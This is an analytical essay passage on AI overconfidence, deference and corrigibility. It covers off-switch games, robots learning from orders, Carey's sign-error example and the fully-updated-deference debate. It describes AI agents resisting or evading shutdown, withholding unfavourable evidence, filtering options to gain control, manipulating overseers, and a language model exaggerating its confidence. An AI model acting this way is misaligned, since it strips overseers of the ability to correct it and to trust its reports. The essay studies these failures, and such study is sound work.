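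In the database example, however, overconfidence does much more harm than underconfidence. Suppose the true chance of a loss is 0.01% and the agent thinks it is 1%. The agent asks first when it should just act, and the company gives up about 0.45, roughly a tenth of what it gave up from the opposite mistake. Underconfidence may also be easier to fix. Espitia (2026) points out in *Confidence and Organizations* that if an employee has too little faith in his own information, the organisation can make the decision itself. It gives up little by doing so, because he would hardly have used the information anyway.

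### Acting, keeping authority and persuading

The harm an AI's overconfidence causes depends partly on whether the AI acts without asking, keeps authority for later use, or tries to change the human's mind.

Acting without asking gives the agent a weight of 1. The overconfident agent in the planning example would choose a lower weight if it could set it freely, but it may only be able to share the decision equally or take it over. In that case it expects a loss of 0.3125 from sharing and 0.25 from deciding alone, so it takes over. The true loss is 1, twice the 0.5 from sharing. Any agent that believes its own variance is less than a third of the human's will make the same choice between these two options. An agent that thinks the engineer's judgment is useful can therefore still exclude her completely if the only alternative is to give her an equal say.

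An agent that already has control can increase its influence by not handing it back. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) proposes a rule for switching control between a person and a machine according to the estimated future costs of leaving each in charge. The machine keeps control while the estimated advantage of human control stays below a threshold. The threshold is lower for an attentive person who is more likely to override the machine. If the person is in control, the machine can take over only by mutual agreement. Under this rule, a machine that underestimated the costs of its own control would keep control too long, and even longer with a person who seldom intervened.

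*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, actual control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A system that chooses which options managers see, and how to describe the trade-offs, can gain real authority while the managers still sign off on everything. An overconfident agent might leave out options it considers clearly inferior, which would increase its influence without anyone having agreed to that.

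Persuasion looks like the most benign route, since the human still makes the decision. A theorem by Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, explains why it would appeal to an AI that is sure it is right. When two people hold different beliefs, each expects new evidence to bring the other closer to their own view, on average. In the simplest version, if person i believes a quantity is mᵢ and person j believes it is mⱼ, then i expects j's estimate after seeing the evidence to be

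(1 − α)mⱼ + αmᵢ

where α is between 0 and 1 and is larger for more informative evidence.

Suppose the agent thinks a project will take 10 days, the engineer thinks it will take 20, and a pilot study has an α of 0.5. The agent expects the study to lower the engineer's estimate to 15, while the engineer expects it to raise the agent's to 15. If the engineer is right, the study will, on average, leave her estimate unchanged and move the agent's toward it. Showing people all the evidence is therefore a fairly safe way for an overconfident AI to seek influence, because if the AI is wrong, the evidence will tend to correct it rather than persuade them.

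However, the agent may not want to share all the evidence. Suppose the pilot study points to 24 days, and the agent revises its own estimate to 17. If it shares the result, the engineer will raise her estimate from 20 to 22, further from the agent's own. As long as she doesn't know about the study, the agent expects a better plan if it says nothing. It would have shared the result if the study had pointed to 16 days.

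*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) found that advisers disclose information strategically when their opinions differ from those of the person they advise, even if the two have the same preferences. A larger difference makes this worse, but it also gives the adviser more reason to gather information. A 2007 version of the paper attributes that added incentive partly to a "persuasion" motive and concludes that a decision maker should choose an adviser who disagrees with her at least somewhat. Some disagreement between an AI and its user could therefore be useful, provided the AI can't easily hide what it finds.

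The theorem describes ideal reasoners who hold to their initial beliefs despite knowing that the other person disagrees. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) tested its predictions on people. Participants did expect evidence to move others towards their own view, but they thought more accurate evidence would make only slightly more difference. An AI with similar expectations would see little point in gathering better evidence to convince the engineer, so acting without her might seem more attractive.

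### How much depends on the assumptions?

The planning example assumed that the agent's errors and the engineer's were unrelated. In practice, they might have relied on the same misleading document. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the general form of Bates and Granger's rule, which takes such overlap into account. For two estimates whose errors have covariance c, the best weight is

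w* = (h − c) / (a + h − 2c)

When the agent and the engineer are equally accurate, the best weight is still one half, but shared errors make an overconfident agent want more influence. If it believes its variance is 0.25 and knows that the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it chooses a weight of 1 for its own estimate and ignores the engineer's, reasoning that hers mostly repeats its mistakes and adds more of her own. It would accept a loss of up to 0.1875 per decision to get this weight, compared with 0.1125 for the weight it chose when the errors were unrelated.

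Even an agent that doesn't overrate itself can get the weight wrong, because it has to estimate the variances from limited data. Forecasters have repeatedly found that a simple average does better than weights calculated to be optimal. One explanation, described in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), is that the estimated weight can vary so much from sample to sample that it is often further from the optimum than equal weights are. An AI with only a short record of its own and the human's performance should therefore be wary of any calculation that gives its own judgment most of the weight.

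If the agent and the human want the same thing, errors in the agent's confidence can only make its decisions worse by the human's standards. Espitia shows that such errors can sometimes help when their interests conflict. Suppose a report justifies cutting a bonus by 6%, but the manager who decides dislikes making cuts and goes only half as far as he thinks he should. He cuts the bonus by 3% if he is well calibrated, but by the correct 6% if he trusts the report too much and thinks it justifies a 12% cut. Overconfidence helps here only because it offsets his reluctance to make cuts. In Espitia's model, if the conflict of interest is the same whatever the employee observes, the organisation does best with a well-calibrated employee.

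An AI that doesn't share its user's goals can also seek influence without being overconfident. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an agent that knows its chance of success on each task and earns a fee whenever a user delegates to it, even if it fails. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of the game. If the user believed the agent was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its chance of success without damaging its reputation.

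When the researchers put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true odds, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that this behaviour would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, so even a sophisticated user could not recover it. Better calibration would not have helped, because the model had already been given the odds.

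Finally, the examples assume that the AI maximises expected value. An agent with a fixed rule to ask before changing a database will ask however confident it is, and so will an agent that is sufficiently averse to large losses. In the database example, the overconfident agent would still ask if it treated the loss of 500 as more than about 10.5 times its actual size. Caution can therefore compensate for overconfidence, but to choose the right amount of caution, the designer would need to know roughly how overconfident the agent is.

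An agent could instead value control beyond the results it expects from it, as people seem to. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given what they believed about their chances, participants would have made the most money by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control.

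A working-paper version of *The Control Premium* compares participants with people who have accurate beliefs and care only about money. Overconfidence explained part of the difference, but 34% of it could be explained only by a preference for control. Correcting the participants' beliefs would not have removed that part.

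## How can an assistant that learns from people become overconfident?

So far, the overconfident agents have started with mistaken beliefs. A real assistant has to learn what people want from what they say and do. Whether this learning corrects its mistakes depends on its built-in model of people. If the model leaves out something people care about, the assistant can grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

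### Learning from orders

The off-switch game takes the AI's uncertainty as given, while *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to reduce its uncertainty by learning. In every round, a human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. Each action has features, such as the speed and price of a delivery route, and its value to the human is a weighted sum of those features. Only the human knows the weights, so the robot has to infer them from her orders. Her orders are an imperfect guide because she is noisily rational, meaning that she sometimes orders the wrong action.

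The researchers define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is how much more the human gets, on average, than she would from a robot that always obeyed:

A = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can improve on her orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys if it has a correct model of the human, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected value. It can always choose to obey, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better, and with a correct model those expectations are right on average. If the human is perfectly rational, this robot always obeys.

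If the human is fallible, the robot obeys her less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The robot isn't overconfident, because it has become the better judge. But its disobedience makes it harder to control if anything is wrong with it. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) describes the same trade-off in language models, where a model that pushes back against bad instructions is also harder to correct.

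The theorem fails if the robot's model is wrong, but theorists still commonly assume that the model is right. For example, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows earlier work in assuming that the human and the robot both know how likely each possible goal was at the outset.

### When the model leaves something out

Milli and colleagues simulated humans who chose among ten actions and cared about ten features, to see what happens when a robot has the wrong model of what a human cares about. Some robots were missing some of these features, while others had extra ones that made no difference to the human. The robots with missing features obeyed less than they would have with a correct model, and the human could do worse with them than with a robot that always obeyed. The robots with extra features obeyed more, and they still eventually reached the largest possible advantage over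 a robot that always obeyed.

Part of the explanation is that a robot of this kind acts on its best estimate of the weights, so it obeys an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. Suppose a coding agent must install one of three software libraries and the only feature it knows about is speed. It reasons that the engineer should want the fastest library if she likes speed and the slowest if she dislikes it. She asks for the middle one because it is the easiest to maintain. No weight on speed could explain this, so the agent treats the order as a slip and installs a different library. An agent that also tracked something irrelevant, such as the length of each library's name, could explain any of the three orders, so it would tend to obey her until it learned that she didn't care about names.

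The agent that knows only about speed is overconfident relative to the engineer. It overrates its own estimate of what she wants, and it underrates her judgment by treating a choice she made for a good reason as an error. Milli and colleagues warn that in such cases the autonomy advantage can become "the rebellion regret".

A robot can also be wrong about how error-prone the human is, and the consequences depend on how it learns. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make her past orders most probable and ignores any prior beliefs about what people want. For a noisily rational human, those probabilities depend only on the weights divided by β, the measure of how error-prone she is. A robot that thinks β is twice its true value will therefore double its estimate of every weight, which leaves its ranking of the actions unchanged. The optimal Bayesian robot's ranking can change because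 it balances her orders against its prior beliefs. If it overestimates β, it relies too little on her orders and too much on those beliefs.

The maximum-likelihood robot tolerates being wrong about how noisy people's choices are, but not about what kind of errors they make. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested a robot that assumed people were noisily rational when they were irrational in other ways. The wrong assumption impaired its inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person might head for a small reward nearby because she doesn't notice a larger one further away. The robot would conclude that she values the larger reward barely more than the small one.

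A robot can also learn the wrong preferences when it is mistaken about what options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she has no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will learn that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot that is wrong about what a person could have chosen learns the opposite of what that person wants.

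These problems also arise in language models. Developers train them using statistical models of people's preferences, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that errors in those statistical models can make the language models behave suboptimally.

It is unclear how large the errors would be in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in a model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors about what people want. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they had to choose those biases adversarially. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error about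 what people want is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour. If those assumptions hold, improving an assistant's model of people should steadily make the assistant more reliable, even if the model is never perfect.

### A test for missing features

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to discover that its model is wrong. They prove that a maximum-likelihood robot will follow the first order it receives as long as some set of weights could make the ordered action best. A robot with the right model should therefore almost always be willing to obey a first order, so unwillingness to obey suggests that the model is wrong.

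The robot begins by obeying ten orders regardless of its own judgment. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. If it would have disobeyed more than a small fraction of them, it concludes that it is probably missing features and keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgment. In the simulations, robots with missing features performed better with this test than without it, and robots with all the features performed no worse.

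The test can miss small gaps. The proof implies that, with ten actions to choose from, a robot that knows nine of the ten features will almost always pass, because for any of the ten actions, some set of weights on those nine features makes it the best. This might do little harm unless the human cares a great deal about the missing feature.

A robot can also find a wrong explanation that fits. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot's model included a laptop on the table but not distance from a person. Some people happened to keep the arm away from the laptop too, and from one such demonstration the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting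 the laptop. It became less confident when it considered all 12 demonstrations together, because the other people had ignored the laptop. Bobu and colleagues were testing their own method of detecting a wrong model, but Milli and colleagues' test has the same weakness because it checks only for orders that the robot can't explain.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a worse failure. Suppose a robot cannot tell a better action from a worse one, and always performs the worse one when it tries to do either. The human always orders the better action. The robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, then performs the worse action forever. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will permanently ignore her instructions to stop.

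A model that predicts people's behaviour well may still infer their goals poorly. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, used data from an experiment in which some participants tried to teach their goals to a learner. A model that assumed these participants were teaching predicted their behaviour better than one that assumed they were simply pursuing their goals. Yet a robot that used the first model was no better at inferring the goals, and if anything slightly worse.

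### A sign error

Carey's main example shows how an AI can ignore an order to stop while still trying to serve the human. An AI has to choose between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action is good for half of all people and terrible for the other half, and only the human knows which group she is in. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the AI's reward function, the formula it uses to work out how much each action is worth to her. The faulty AI then counts a large loss as a large gain:

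| | Risky action, if it suits her | Risky action, if it doesn't | Safe action | Shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | −50 | 1 | 0 |
| Value according to the faulty AI | 2 | 54 | 1 | 0 |

A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it believes that the action is worth at least 2 to everybody. In half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, the human loses 50. This lowers the AI's average value by 2.5, so even if the AI behaves perfectly whenever its reward function is correct, its average value is about −1.05.

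Now suppose she can tell the AI to shut down after it has started on the risky action. This doesn't help if the AI treats her instruction only as evidence about what she wants. The faulty AI's model includes no kind of person who would benefit from stopping, so it can only interpret the instruction as a mistake. It calculates that obeying would deprive her of 2 or 54. The proof in the off-switch game does not apply, because it assumes the AI knows that a rational human would stop an action only if it was harmful.

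The faulty AI's certainty does as much damage as the sign error. Suppose it had allowed a 1% chance that the sign was wrong, and thought the human gave the wrong order 0.5% of the time. When she told it to stop, it would consider it about equally likely that she had made a mistake or that the sign was wrong and the action would hurt her. Continuing would then be worth about −11 on average, so the AI would stop. This 1% doubt is enough because the human is so reliable and the possible loss is so large.

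Doubts about which group the human belongs to would not help, however, because the AI considers only two values possible and both are positive. Carey argues that an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which could contain errors.

A simpler option is to hard-code the AI to shut down whenever the human tells it to, regardless of what it believes. She can then order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one instead. She gets 1 if the AI works properly and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. Carey chose these numbers to illustrate the problem, so they aren't estimates of how often such errors occur or how much a real off switch would be worth.

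The hard-coded stop works only if the AI cannot avoid it. Carey considers a version in which the AI can reach the same outcome by a route where the shutdown instruction isn't available. The faulty AI, which previously ignored the instruction, now takes that route to prevent it, because it knows the human might otherwise stop it. The average value is negative again. Carey shows that some simple changes to the AI's rewards do not reliably solve this problem. Carey and Everitt (2023) later reviewed such proposals in *Human Control* and found that no existing algorithm gave an AI an incentive to accept correction in all plausible toy examples.

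### Why more data may not help

An AI with a correct model usually gets closer to the truth and becomes less uncertain as it collects more data. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, a paper about fitting scientific models to measurements, explains that when the model is wrong, estimates usually still converge, but they can't converge to the truth because the model doesn't include it. Suppose that whenever the engineer chose a slow library, it was also the easiest to maintain. An agent that knows only about speed might suspect after ten choices that she likes slow software, and be almost certain after a thousand. It would then confidently pick a slow library that is hard to maintain.

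Making the model more flexible does not necessarily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is cannot infer what she wants from her behaviour alone. The same choices could come from someone pursuing one goal well or a different goal badly. Neither watching her in more situations nor preferring the simplest explanation resolves this ambiguity. The observer has to assume something about how the person's choices relate to her interests, and that assumption could be wrong.

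Learning can even make an overconfident agent's decisions worse if its actions affect what it observes. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) models a person who overrates his own ability and works with a teammate whose ability he doesn't know. When the team does worse than he expected, he concludes that his teammate is less able than he thought, because he doesn't doubt himself. He then takes more control of the work, which lowers the team's performance, and he blames his teammate for that too.

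For example, suppose an agent and an engineer each have an ability of 10. Their output is the sum of their abilities, minus 0.8 for every point by which the agent's reliance on her is above or below her ability. The agent at first rates her ability correctly and sets its reliance at 10, so they produce 20. But it believes its own ability is 11, so it expects 21. If it could not change its reliance, it would explain the shortfall by lowering its estimate of her ability to about 9.4, and output would stay at 20. If it can change its reliance, it lowers that to 9.4 too, output falls, and it lowers its estimate again. This repeats until it believes her ability is 5. It then expects an output of 16 and gets 16, so overrating itself by one point has reduced their output by four.

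At this point, the agent's predictions are right on average, so it has no reason to reconsider. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, beliefs always settle at such a point, and that the agent's errors would pass a statistical check even with infinite data. An agent that underrated itself by one point would lose only about 0.4. It would rely on the engineer too much at first, and the resulting drop in output would move its estimate of her back towards the truth.

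The model assumes that the agent never revises its view of its own ability. Heidhues and colleagues get the same result if the agent starts out uncertain about its ability but overestimates its own contribution. An AI that received accurate scores for its own work could escape the trap. People don't always escape it. *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020) describes an experiment in which overconfident participants' beliefs about how accurately a marker graded their work got worse as they learned.

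### Losing the evidence

An AI that has a low opinion of an engineer's judgment learns less from her corrections. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that its plan is good, and the engineer objects several times, each for an independent reason. If the AI thinks her objections are right 90% of the time, three are enough to change its mind. If it thinks they are right 55% of the time, it takes 23. If it thinks they are no better than a coin toss, no number of objections will change its mind. The AI may also treat each objection to a plan it is sure about as further evidence that she is unreliable, and give the next one even less weight.

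Some robots discount corrections by design. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it further away from her. A robot that has no concept of distance from people detects only that the arm is now closer to the table, and it wrongly learns to stay close to the table. Bobu and colleagues' method avoids this by having the robot estimate how well it can explain each push. If it is certain that it cannot explain one, it leaves its beliefs unchanged, so it also fails to learn what the person wants. This is safe if the robot then asks for help, but dangerous if it carries on with its original plan.

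Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) argue in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* that people can keep a mistaken model of the world because they ignore information that the model implies is irrelevant. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an agent switches to another model if it fits the data sufficiently better, but some wrong models survive this comparison because they lead the agent to act in ways that produce only the data they predict. For example, very pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and never see the returns that would change their minds, while very optimistic ones trade and gradually learn the truth. Similarly, an assistant that underrates people's judgment may stop asking for it, and so miss the answers that would correct its mistake.

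Current assistants can also turn thin evidence into lasting assumptions about a user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models that keep notes about users between conversations. During a chat about something unrelated, such as organising a garage, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The notes recorded this trait in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 5% when the user made no such remark. Stored preferences like these led the models to omit critical information from later answers, often without any sign of the omission. The experiment did not measure how confident the models were in their notes, but users are unlikely to correct an omission they can't see.

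## Would a well-calibrated AI still decline to defer?

Correcting an AI's overconfidence removes one reason for it to decide alone, but others remain. The simplest is that the AI may know something the human doesn't.

### Private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters about the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It keeps the human perfectly rational and attaches no penalty to asking, so any reluctance by the AI to ask must come from what each player knows.

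In their File Deletion Game, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI obtains some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. Only the AI knows which code it has. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

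| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

If the AI always asks, the user refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average. The two do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is then worth 1 on average, and modern code is worth 2.5 because the user allows it only on version 2.0. The overall average is 1.75, which is higher than under any other arrangement.

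The AI in this game correctly believes that legacy code has a 50% chance of failing, so it is not overconfident. It acts alone because legacy code does little harm when it fails, and because the user would be judging the code without knowing its type.

The game would be worth 2 if the AI could tell her the type and she made every decision herself, or if she told the AI her version and let it decide. Garber and colleagues prove a general form of this result: if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make the decision without any loss, even if it doesn't know everything about the situation. In the original off-switch game, the human is better informed, so the AI can always defer.

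An AI can defer less when the human knows more, as Garber and colleagues show with a variant of the game. The operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A is worth 1 on version 1.0, −2 on 1.1 and 3 on 2.0, while type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI should always ask her, which is worth 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, the AI should run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which is worth 4/3 on average.

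The extra digit makes her answers about type A worse. She doesn't know which type she is judging, so she goes by the average of the two. She refuses version 1.0 because type B would be a disaster, although type A would help. She approves version 1.1 because type B would help, although type A would do harm. When she could see only the first digit, she refused both, which was better on average than running type A.

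If both players choose the best possible policies, more information never leaves them worse off. But a person may not consider what the AI's decision to ask reveals about what it knows. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, so an AI might have reason to keep her less informed. Letting the AI send messages may not help either, because in some games adding one possible message changes the best policy from always asking to hardly ever asking.

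An AI can fail to ask even when it knows that its action is harmful. In Tong's warehouse example, the operator believes there is a 30% chance that the robot's plan is hazardous. She would gain 430 from a safe retrieval and lose 840 from a hazardous one, so she expects the plan to be worth 49 and would let it proceed even if the robot asked. The robot knows that the bracket is failing, but it can only go ahead or ask. Asking involves a loss, and the robot expects her to approve anyway, so it goes ahead. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the robot is already right about the bracket. A shared understanding that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard would help, because the operator would then treat the question as a warning and stop the plan. Tong shows that she might also learn to distrust such plans over repeated rounds by seeing how they turn out.

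A designer could require the AI to always ask for approval. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives deference its own reward, weighted so heavily that usefulness can never outweigh it. An AI built this way waits for approval regardless of what it or the user knows. In the File Deletion Game, always asking would reduce the payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the AI could not also tell the user which code it had.

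That loss may be worth accepting. Garber and colleagues point out that the best policy in their games serves the human only as well as the payoff function describes what she wants. If the function leaves out something she cares about, an AI that maximises it by avoiding her veto could harm her.

### Fully updated deference

An AI may also stop deferring once it has learned everything people can teach it. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an online encyclopedia entry, sets out this argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has defended. An assistant defers because it is uncertain what people want, but it can reduce that uncertainty by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down.

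Suppose an AI thinks people have one of three equally likely goals and know which one it is. It starts to pursue the first goal, and its programmers reach for the off switch. The AI infers that the first goal was wrong and that the other two are now equally likely. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the AI would achieve 100 by pursuing the right goal, 0 by pursuing the wrong one and 40 by compromising between the remaining two, while people would achieve 60 without it. Picking one of the two at random would achieve 50 on average, so shutting down seems best, because people are less capable than the AI but know which goal to pursue.

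However, the AI could also stay on, find out which goal is right and then pursue it. This is worth 100, minus whatever is lost while it finds out. It will therefore resist shutdown unless it expects to lose more than 40 in the meantime.

Making the AI believe that it can never learn the right goal doesn't solve the problem. The AI was willing to shut down only because it expected people to act on the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If it thinks their behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it has no reason to defer to them. It will average over the goals it still considers possible and act as if the result were a known goal.

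If the AI has learned the right goal, people are better off with it running. The danger is that it has learned the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is uncertain only about the colour. Once it asks and learns that the answer is red, it has no further reason to listen to anyone.

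The obvious reply is that this AI began by ruling out what people actually want. If it had given the truth some probability and learned properly from the evidence, it would refuse to shut down only when shutting down would be worse for people. A more capable AI should also make fewer mistakes about when that is. Stuart Russell made a similar objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He said that complete certainty in something completely false should never arise, and that an AI whose goal was very slightly wrong could still do far better for people than they would do alone. He also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI has a reason to propose it and let people refuse.

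Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can predict when it will reach that point. He believes any learning rule people currently know how to write down would by then have settled on something far from human values. Nobody would need to switch off an AI with a perfect rule, but if the programmers got one line of the rule wrong, the AI would not let them fix it.

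Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky and Russell disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's argument works, and if not, Russell's does. An AI's uncertainty about its goals doesn't settle this, because designers still need a learning method that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers became interested in correctable AI because they hoped they wouldn't have to find such a method. Uncertainty could still be useful for a while. If cognitive scientists' models of people improve as quickly as AI does, each generation of assistants might be reliable enough for its tasks.

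The argument therefore doesn't show that a well-calibrated AI would resist correction to people's detriment, but it raises the question of how anyone would know that the AI was well calibrated about human values. Researchers can check whether its patches work and whether it predicts an engineer's choices. They have no established answers about what people would want after thinking it through, and an AI that predicts people's choices well could still be wrong about that.

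An AI that no longer sees any reason to defer might manipulate its overseers instead of openly resisting shutdown. *The Veto Variable* explains why an agent that places no value on human corrections might see little harm in this, even if its goal is to promote human welfare. Suppose 80 people can override an agent that serves 8 billion. If the agent counts everyone's welfare equally and manipulating those 80 harms nobody else, it harms only one in 100 million of the people it serves.

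### Can self-doubt reduce deference?

Arbital suggests that a solution may require an AI that expects its own reasoning to go wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including people's attempts to shut it down. Most decision-makers instead revise their beliefs and then trust the result. But an AI that doubts itself in this way won't necessarily defer to people more.

Neth argues that an agent may rationally refuse free information if it isn't sure it will respond correctly. Good's theorem about free information assumes the agent is certain it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. A real AI has reason to doubt this, because calculating exactly how to revise beliefs can be too complex even for very powerful computers, and any physical system can malfunction.

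For example, suppose a coding agent thinks a patch has a 90% chance of being good, which is worth 10, and a 10% chance of being bad, which is a loss of 20. Installing it is worth 7 on average. The engineer has written an accurate report on whether the patch is good. If the agent reads the report and responds correctly, it installs only a good patch, which is worth 9. But suppose there is a probability q that it will draw the opposite conclusion, rejecting a good patch or installing a bad one. Reading the report is then worth

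(1 − q) × 9 − q × 2 = 9 − 11q

If q is more than about 18%, the agent does better to install the patch without reading the report. If the agent were 99% sure the patch was good, a q of 2% would be enough.

Being free to ignore the report doesn't help the coding agent, because it doubts what it will do after reading the report, whereas Rob in the hotel example doubted Alice's answer.

Whether this doubt reduces deference depends on how the human's answer takes effect. If the agent has to interpret the engineer's answer before acting on it, it may prefer not to ask. If the engineer can install or block the patch herself, the outcome no longer depends on the agent's reasoning, and leaving the decision to her is worth 9 however large q is. An AI that distrusts its own reasoning therefore has more reason to accept an off switch that humans control directly than to ask for advice.

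Attitudes to risk can also make an agent avoid information. Neth discusses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which an agent gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. In one version, the agent values a gamble at its worst outcome, plus each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of getting it.

Suppose an action is equally likely to gain or lose 10, and a free report on it is right 75% of the time. Without the report, this agent does nothing, which is worth 0. If it read a favourable report, it would value the action at 1.25 and go ahead. But before reading, it faces a 37.5% chance of gaining 10, a 12.5% chance of being misled into losing 10, and a 50% chance of doing nothing. It values this gamble at about −0.94, so it prefers not to read the report. An agent that cared only about the average outcome would value reading it at 2.5.

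The same agent would also switch itself off rather than leave the decision to a human who was right 75% of the time. This is safer than acting without permission, though not very helpful. Designers might want an assistant to share people's caution, which can make an overconfident agent ask before risking a large loss. But these examples show that caution can also keep an agent from asking, so designers can't assume that a more cautious AI will always ask more often.

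### When should a human delegate?

The human faces a similar problem, since she must decide how much to rely on an AI when she is unsure of its accuracy and its goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* also considers the AI's "reach", the problems and options it has access to. It argues that letting an AI make every decision is much harder to justify than letting it make decisions of a particular kind.

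The human would be willing to delegate every possible decision only if knowing what the AI believed and valued would lead her to share its preferences between actions. Few people could say this of any adviser. But a badly calibrated AI can still be useful for a narrower set of decisions. The paper gives the example of an agent that says there is a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and a 40% chance when rain is impossible. Someone who otherwise has no idea whether it will rain should let this agent bet for her, although it will turn down some bets she would accept if she knew its forecast.

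In another of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get 0. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide. Bob has looked inside a different box and ruled out one of the three values, but his interests differ from hers. Opening the box is equally likely to be worth 4 more to him than to her or 3 less.

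If Bob shared Alice's interests exactly, letting him decide would be worth about 2.33 to her. With his actual interests, it is worth about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If she doesn't know whether he shares her interests, she should delegate if there is more than a 20% chance that he does. This threshold is low because a misaligned Bob does only slightly worse than she would.

Delegating can also be justified when the other agent has more options. In a third example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and interests, but she can choose from three kinds of box and he can choose from five. Alice makes about 0.67 per box on average and Bob makes 1.9, because he has access to better boxes. She would gain by delegating even if he kept 1 per box for himself. But an AI with more options than a human can also get into worse situations. The paper's examples are sophisticated manipulation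 and high-stakes automated negotiations.

A misaligned AI can do more damage if the human can't check its claims. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) imagine a designer who knows that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, and treating someone who doesn't is a loss of 1. Without further information, the designer would treat nobody. An AI then examines an attribute that divides the patients into two groups, one containing 40% of them and the other 60%, and reports how many in each group need the treatment.

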